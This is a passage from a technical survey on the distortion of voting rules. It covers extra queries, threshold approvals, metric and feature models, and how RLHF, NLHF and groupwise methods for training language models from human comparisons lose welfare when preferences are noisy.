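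### Extra questions and stronger assumptions

Later work returns to the worst case but gives the designer a little more information, either by asking people for more than a ranking or by assuming more about where their utilities come from.

| What the designer has | Distortion with a fixed winner | Distortion with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings, unit-sum utilities | order m² | order √m |
| Rankings and λ exact utilities per person | order m^(1/λ) | at most the same |
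| Approvals at t thresholds, unit-sum utilities, no rankings | order m^(1/t) | order m^(1/(t+1)) |
| Rankings by distance | 3 | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |
| Rankings, utilities linear in d known features | between order d² and d³ | order √d |

*Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) studies rules that can query a person's exact utility for a chosen alternative. With order log² m queries per person, its method achieves a distortion that stays constant however many alternatives there are. The method first queries the utility of the person's favourite, then uses binary search to find the last alternative in their ranking worth at least half as much. It assigns that alternative's utility to every alternative ranked above it, which underestimates their utilities by a factor of at most two. Further searches find the cut-offs for a quarter, an eighth and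 so on.

With 100 alternatives, each search takes about seven questions and there are about seven cut-offs, so the method asks about nearly half the list. It is useful mainly for very long lists. It can do without the unit-sum convention only because it treats different people's numbers as comparable. The distortion remains constant even if the answers are imprecise, as long as each is within a constant factor of the truth. With unit-sum utilities, questions such as "is this worth at least three times as much to you as that?" can replace the exact numbers.

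Asking each person a few questions can greatly reduce distortion. *Every Bit Helps* (Ebadian and Shah, 2025) chooses the questions using stable committees, the idea behind the stable lottery rule. For any fixed number λ of questions per person, its method achieves distortion of order m^(1/λ), or n^(1/λ) if there are fewer people than alternatives, and no deterministic method has a better order in m. With two questions per person, a deterministic method can therefore achieve distortion of order √m, which otherwise requires a lottery and unit-sum utilities. Caragiannis and Fehrs proved that a deterministic method needs at least order log m questions for constant distortion. Anshelevich and colleagues report a conjecture that this many are also enough.

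Instead of ranking the alternatives, people could also approve those whose utility to them is above a threshold. In *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*, Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris (2026) use t thresholds, the same for everyone, to divide utilities into bands, and each person reports which band each alternative falls in. Their rule treats each utility as equal to the lower end of its band and adds these values up for each alternative. The deterministic version picks the alternative with the highest total. The randomized version does so half the time and otherwise picks an alternative uniformly at random.

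With 100 people, 100 alternatives and a threshold of 0.1, each person approves every alternative worth at least a tenth of their total utility, which is set to 1. Let W be the welfare of the best alternative. People who don't approve it contribute less than 10 to W in total, and everyone else contributes at most 1 each, so it has at least W − 10 approvals. The most approved alternative has at least as many, each worth 0.1 or more, and a random pick has an expected welfare of 1. A lottery that chooses between these two options with equal probability therefore has an expected welfare of at least (W − 10)/20 + 1/2 = W/20. Its distortion is at most 20, the same bound that the stable lottery rule gets from complete rankings. With two thresholds the bound falls to 9.3, and with order log m thresholds it stays constant as the number of alternatives, m, grows. Making one yes-or-no judgment per alternative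 is less work than ranking all 100, although people may find it odd to judge whether one alternative is worth a tenth of the total value of all of them.

**Assuming distances.** In metric distortion, people and alternatives are points in an unknown space, and each person ranks the alternatives from nearest to farthest. The aim is to minimize the total distance from people to the chosen alternative, so distortion is that total divided by the lowest possible total. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, points out that this model needs no convention like unit-sum, because the common space already puts everyone's distances on one scale. Distances also limit how far people can disagree. For example, if you live near me and I live near the library, you can't live far from the library.

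Suppose two people prefer different sites, and the sites are 4 km apart. One person may live at her preferred site and the other halfway between the two. Their distances then total 2 km to her site and 6 km to the other. The roles could equally be reversed, so any fixed choice has a distortion of at least 3, while tossing a coin gives 2.

Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved in 2020 that a deterministic rule can always achieve a metric distortion of 3. A later rule called Plurality Veto achieves the same bound with a simple procedure. Each alternative starts with one point for each voter who ranks it first. The voters then take turns removing a point from their least favourite alternative that still has any, and the last alternative with points wins.

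Progress on lotteries was slower. Choosing a random voter's favourite also gives a distortion of 3, and the best known upper bound was 2.753 for about three years. In 2026 it fell to 2.5, then to Shah's 2.1441, and then to 2.1248 in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* by Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026). The proved lower limit is 2.11264, which leaves a gap of about 0.012. Their rule generalizes the stable lottery, and the main ideas of the analysis came from the OpenAI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

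The constant depends on having full rankings. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, study rules that use only the share of voters who prefer one alternative to the other in each pair. The best randomized rule of this kind has a distortion of 3, and the best deterministic rule has a distortion between 3.1828 and 3.8284.

Low distortion in this model matters little if people's preferences don't follow the distances. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah, 2023) notes that people may prefer a farther site because it is on their way to work, or judge a politician by whom their friends support. With unit-sum utilities, the distortion of Plurality Veto can grow without limit as more people vote. The harmonic rule and the stable lottery rule do well with unit-sum utilities but can do badly with distances,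 because half the time they pick an alternative at random, and it may be arbitrarily far away. Gkatzelis and colleagues modify both kinds of rule to fix these problems. Their modified harmonic rule has constant distortion with distances and, up to a logarithmic factor, order √m with unit-sum utilities. A designer who doesn't know which model fits can use it with little loss in the growth rates, though the constants may be worse.

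**Assuming known features.** *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes each alternative by d features, such as how cheap, quiet or spicy a restaurant is. A voter's utility is a weighted sum of these features, and the designer knows the features but not the weights. Each alternative's features must be nonnegative and add up to 1, and so must each voter's weights. The alternatives must also be varied enough to reflect every voter's tastes. If every alternative is its own feature, the model reduces to the unit-sum model.

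The bounds then depend on the number of features, d, not on the number of alternatives. For 10,000 restaurants with 25 features, the relevant growth rate is √25 = 5, compared with √10,000 = 100 in the unit-sum model. The best lottery is an adapted stable lottery. To choose a winner without a lottery, Ge and colleagues take the strongest alternative in each feature and hold a plurality vote among these finalists, which gives a distortion of order d³. Adding a near-copy of an existing alternative doesn't weaken either guarantee. Ge and colleagues' motivating case is a language model's answers to a prompt, which are too numerous to list, so a bound that grows with the number of alternatives would be useless. If the designer doesn't know the features, the best proved bound for a lottery rises from order √d to order d.

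## Learning from human comparisons to train language models

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so for each prompt it amounts to a lottery over possible answers. Developers adjust this lottery by showing annotators two answers to a prompt, asking which is better, and training the model on their choices. Annotators often disagree, and their choices don't show how strongly they feel, so the developer faces the same problem as the designer of a voting rule.

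Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply distortion to this process, citing the 2012 paper by Boutilier and colleagues. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every possible answer, and the utilities don't have to add up to 1. Social welfare is the average utility over all users. The developer draws pairs of answers at random from some data distribution, and users choose between them according to the Bradley–Terry model. A user who values x at u and y at v picks x with probability

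1 / (1 + e^(−β(u − v)))

The parameter β, the inverse temperature, sets how reliably choices follow utilities. With β = 5, a user who values answer x at 1 and answer y at 0 picks x 99.3% of the time. If the gap is only 0.2, the user picks x 73% of the time. An indifferent user picks each answer half the time.

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It fits a single reward model to all the comparisons, as if they came from one user, and then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards. The trained model must also stay close to a reference model, usually the language model before this stage. Developers measure closeness by KL divergence, which is large when the trained model gives much probability to answers that the reference model rarely produces.

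Distortion now compares the trained model's average utility with the highest average utility of any model within the permitted distance, assuming unlimited human comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

### Why noise helps

Noisy choices carry some information about how strongly people feel. In the earlier tied vote between a and b, b had the higher welfare because its supporters cared far more. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 5, a's nearly indifferent supporters split about evenly and almost all of b's supporters pick b, so b wins by about 75 to 25.

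This is why the new bounds depend on β and not on the number of alternatives, m, whereas the classical bounds grow with √m for lotteries and m² for single winners. But choice probabilities are an imperfect measure of preference strength because the curve flattens as the utility gap grows. With β = 5, halving the gap from 1 to 0.5 lowers the probability of choosing the better answer from 99.3% to 92.4%. Many weak preferences can therefore outvote a few strong ones, even when the strong ones add up to more utility.

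Gölz and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Suppose 4.8% of users value answer a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.02. The majority's preference is so slight that they pick another answer over a only 52.5% of the time, but there are just enough of them to cancel the minority's nearly certain votes for a. Users then split evenly on every pair of answers, so no method can do better than guess which answer is a. But a has an average utility of 0.048, compared with 0.019 for every other answer. When there are many answers, a guess almost always misses a and achieves about 1/2.53 of the best possible average utility.

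Making the majority's preference weaker still gives the general lower bound:

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

The bound is about 2.53 for β = 5 and close to β/2 when β is large. As β approaches 0, the bound approaches 1, but choices become almost random, so the method needs far more comparisons. Gölz and colleagues suggest a plausible β by assuming that a user picks the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, which gives β ≈ 4.6 and a bound of about 2.34.

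The bound applies to every method if each user compares only one pair. With several comparisons per user, a method could detect that the same few people keep choosing alternative a. The bound then covers only rules that satisfy the probabilistic Condorcet loser criterion, meaning they give a probability of at most 1/m to an alternative that loses head-to-head votes against all others. The rules behind RLHF and its main theoretical rival both satisfy this criterion.

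### RLHF as a Borda count

Without the requirement to stay near a reference model, RLHF picks the Borda winner, which here means the answer with the highest average win rate against opponents drawn at random from the data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof for the case in which every answer can have its own reward. Fitting the reward model adjusts the rewards until each answer's predicted average win rate equals the observed one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate against the same opponents, so the rewards rank the answers by average win rate. The trained model then always gives the answer with the highest reward. Ernst Zermelo published the key equation in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments.

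RLHF therefore also has Borda's weaknesses, including its sensitivity to near-copies. In the lunch example, pizza beat noodles by 7 Borda points to 6. Suppose a second noodle bar joins the list and everyone ranks it just below the first. The original noodles now get 11 points and pizza 9, so noodles win although nobody has changed their mind about either. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues report a proof that standard reward fitting isn't robust to such near-copies. One remedy is to give less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the developer then has to decide what counts as close.

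Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a lottery over answers that no other permitted lottery beats on average in head-to-head comparisons, and it doesn't give each answer a reward. Without a reference model, this is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. If one answer wins a majority against every other, the rule always picks it. In the original lunch example, noodles beat both pizza and salad by three to two. Assuming people compare without error, maximal lotteries would therefore choose noodles, whereas Borda chose pizza. If x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, all by the same margin, the rule gives each a probability of one third.

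### Why NLHF reaches the limit

NLHF's distortion exactly matches the lower bound, and the proof by Gölz and colleagues needs little more than one inequality. If β = 5 and a user values x at u and y at v, the probability of picking x is at most

1/2 + 1.25u − 0.493v

The first coefficient is the slope of the choice curve at its steepest point, where the two utilities are equal. The second is how far the probability exceeds 1/2 when u − v is 1. If u is at least v, the curve lies on or below its tangent at the point where the utilities are equal, so the probability is at most 1/2 + 1.25(u − v). If u is smaller than v, the curve lies on or below the straight line joining its values at u − v = −1 and u − v = 0, so the probability is at most 1/2 + 0.493(u − v). Because utilities can't be negative, the inequality follows from these bounds in both cases.

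The right-hand side is linear, so the inequality also holds on average over users and over answers drawn from lotteries. Let N be the average utility of the NLHF lottery and W that of the best permitted lottery. The best lottery can't beat NLHF's on average, so NLHF's wins at least half of their comparisons. Therefore 1.25N − 0.493W is at least 0, and W/N is at most 1.25/0.493, or 2.53. The same steps give the general formula for other values of β.

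The proof uses the reference model only to define which lotteries are permitted, so NLHF keeps its guarantee for any reference model, any permitted distance and any data distribution that includes every pair of answers. The guarantee applies to an exact solution for one prompt, which training a large model only approximates.

### Plurality loses its advantage

Gölz and colleagues object that classical distortion leads to unnatural advice because, among rules that pick a single winner, it favours plurality, which few social choice theorists recommend, over Borda. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) show that distortion favours Borda over plurality when rankings are noisy. They use the Plackett–Luce model, in which a voter fills each place in the ranking by a random draw from the remaining alternatives, and alternatives with higher utility are more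 likely to be drawn. The order of any two alternatives in such a ranking follows the Bradley–Terry model.

Gölz and colleagues had shown that Borda's distortion is at most the square of the general lower bound, or about 6.4 for β = 5. Alipour and Goyal reduce this upper bound to twice the lower bound, or about 5.1. They prove the same bound for Copeland's rule, which elects the alternative that wins the most head-to-head votes. Some developers effectively use Copeland's rule, because they replace split judgments with the majority's choice before fitting rewards.

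| Distortion with noisy rankings | General bound | β = 5, m = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries | (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β) | 2.53 |
| Borda and Copeland | at most twice the line above | at most 5.07 |
| Plurality Veto | at least (β ln m)/6 | at least 3.8 |
| Plurality | grows at least like the smaller of m and e^β | at least 49 |
| A random voter's favourite | grows in proportion to m | about 100 or more |

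Plurality does badly because similar alternatives split the vote. Suppose 98% of voters value each of 99 good alternatives at 1 and the remaining alternative at 0, while the other 2% value only that one. With β = 5, about 1.2% of all voters rank the minority's favourite first, compared with 1.0% for each of the good alternatives. Plurality therefore elects the minority's favourite, whose average utility is 0.02, compared with 0.98 for each good alternative. Borda and Copeland avoid this mistake because the good alternatives win nearly all their comparisons with the minority's favourite.

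Choosing a random voter's favourite fails in a different way. If everyone values one alternative at 0.001 and the rest at 0, their first choices are almost random, so the rule rarely picks the only alternative worth anything. Plurality Veto had the best possible distortion for a single winner when preferences followed distances, but here its distortion grows with the number of alternatives.

This answers the complaint as long as people's choices are moderately noisy. As β grows, the guarantees for Borda and Copeland weaken without limit, and the classical problem returns. The answer also requires people to make more mistakes when they care less. Someone may consistently report a slight preference, such as for one spelling of a word over another, and then the frequency of their choices doesn't indicate how strong the preference is.

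### The dispute over RLHF

The reference model makes RLHF's guarantee much worse in some cases. Gölz and colleagues construct an example with three answers, where c is by far the most common in the comparison data but the reference model almost never produces it. Here is a version with β = 5, in which c appears a thousand times as often as a or b:

| | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
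|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.195 | 0.025 | 0.975 |

Nearly all comparisons of a or b are against c. Answer b wins 3.1% of its comparisons with c, because of the minority, and a wins 3.0%, so b gets the higher reward. This does harm only if the trained model can't choose c, which has the highest reward and the highest welfare. The limit on KL divergence effectively rules c out if the reference model gives it a small enough probability. If the reference model splits the rest equally between a and b, RLHF can then shift almost all the probability to b, although a is nearly eight times as good. With β = 10 and the utility of a reduced to 0.1, this ratio can reach about 640. In general, it grows exponentially in β.

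If the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded for any fixed β. Gölz and colleagues see a similar risk for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The leaderboard fits a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often. The result proves that such sampling can be misleading, but doesn't establish that it has distorted Chatbot Arena's rankings.

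In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues view RLHF more favourably. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. Oko and colleagues trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model. They study RLHF with reward clipping, which truncates the fitted rewards before the language model is trained on them. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the data and its probability under the reference model. For a representative range of constraint strengths, the distortion of this method is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match, it is of order β, the same as for NLHF up to a constant factor.

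Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, state three conditions for the matched case: β is at least 1, the developer has unlimited comparisons for fitting the rewards, and both answers in each pair come independently from the reference model. Gölz and colleagues had left this case open. Their bad example violates the last condition as badly as possible. In it, c dominates the data but is almost absent from the reference model, so B can be arbitrarily large. They also do not clip the rewards in their analysis.

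The two papers are therefore compatible, and the source of the comparisons determines which one better describes a real system. A developer who draws both answers from the reference model has good theoretical grounds for using RLHF with clipping. The grounds are weaker if the developer reuses comparisons of other models' answers, although the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. NLHF has the advantage that its guarantee doesn't depend on whether the compared answers come from the reference model.

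### A guarantee for every group

A lottery with high average utility can still serve some groups badly. Brodkey and colleagues point out that many chatbots have information about their users, from settings or saved conversations, so they can give different users different lotteries. If half the users value only x and the other half only y, any single lottery over x and y has an average utility of 1/2, while giving each half its favourite raises the average to 1.

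Their method, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), takes a list of groups that may overlap, such as younger users and parents. It keeps a lottery and a weight for each group and serves each user a weighted mix of their groups' lotteries. After each comparison, it shifts the lotteries of that user's groups towards the winning answer and gives more weight to groups whose lotteries did better than the mix. The final model averages the mixes from all rounds. With enough data, every group gets the guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population, measured against the best single lottery for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the constraint permits it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

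Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison for each person in the training data, and measured welfare on people they had held out. The six overlapping groups were everyone and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home.

| Coffee study | Average distortion of the worst-off group |
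|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 |
| Equal chance of each coffee, no training | 1.12 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| NLHF | 1.28 |

Both methods that gave everyone the same trained lottery raised average welfare but did worse for the worst-off group than no training. GLHF removed this harm, but its gain over the untrained lottery was small. The simulated comparisons followed the ratings without noise, a case for which the theory gives no guarantee. With β = 4, the figures were similar, at 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF.

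GLHF also chose which coffees to compare as it learned, while NLHF received random pairs. This explains little of the difference, since GLHF still achieved 1.09 with random pairs and noise-free choices. A greater weakness is that the researchers chose the groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, so other groups might benefit less. In a second study, a language model playing various personas, rather than humans, rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?". The worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for NLHF.

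### What the models leave out

All these guarantees assume that everyone has the same β. Comparisons reveal only β multiplied by the difference in utility, so a careful person with mild preferences can look the same as a careless person with strong ones. Someone with β = 10 and a utility gap of 0.2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, as does someone with β = 5 and a gap of 0.4. A method that assumes a common β gives both the same influence, although the second person has twice as much at stake. The earlier problem of comparing utilities between people therefore remains, and limiting everyone's utilities to between 0 and 1 settles it only by convention.

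Gölz and colleagues also analyse one prompt at a time, which assumes that the model can learn the best lottery for each prompt separately. A real reward model has to generalize from a small sample of prompts and answers, and its scores for different answers depend on the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that, because of this, a model whose rewards must be a linear function of fixed features can rank answer y above answer x even when every annotator prefers x.

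Collecting slightly more data from each person could help. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mix of preference types in the population under certain structural assumptions. A developer could then maximize total utility, or pursue a goal that gives more weight to people who are badly off. Response times may also indicate how strong a preference is.

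Annotators may also have reasons to misreport their preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study this problem across many prompts, assuming that utilities are linear in known features. In their model, participants do best by reporting honestly when the rule is to follow the preferences of one participant chosen at random. But for a single noisy vote, Alipour and Goyal's results show that choosing a random person's favourite can lose nearly all the available welfare when there are many alternatives.
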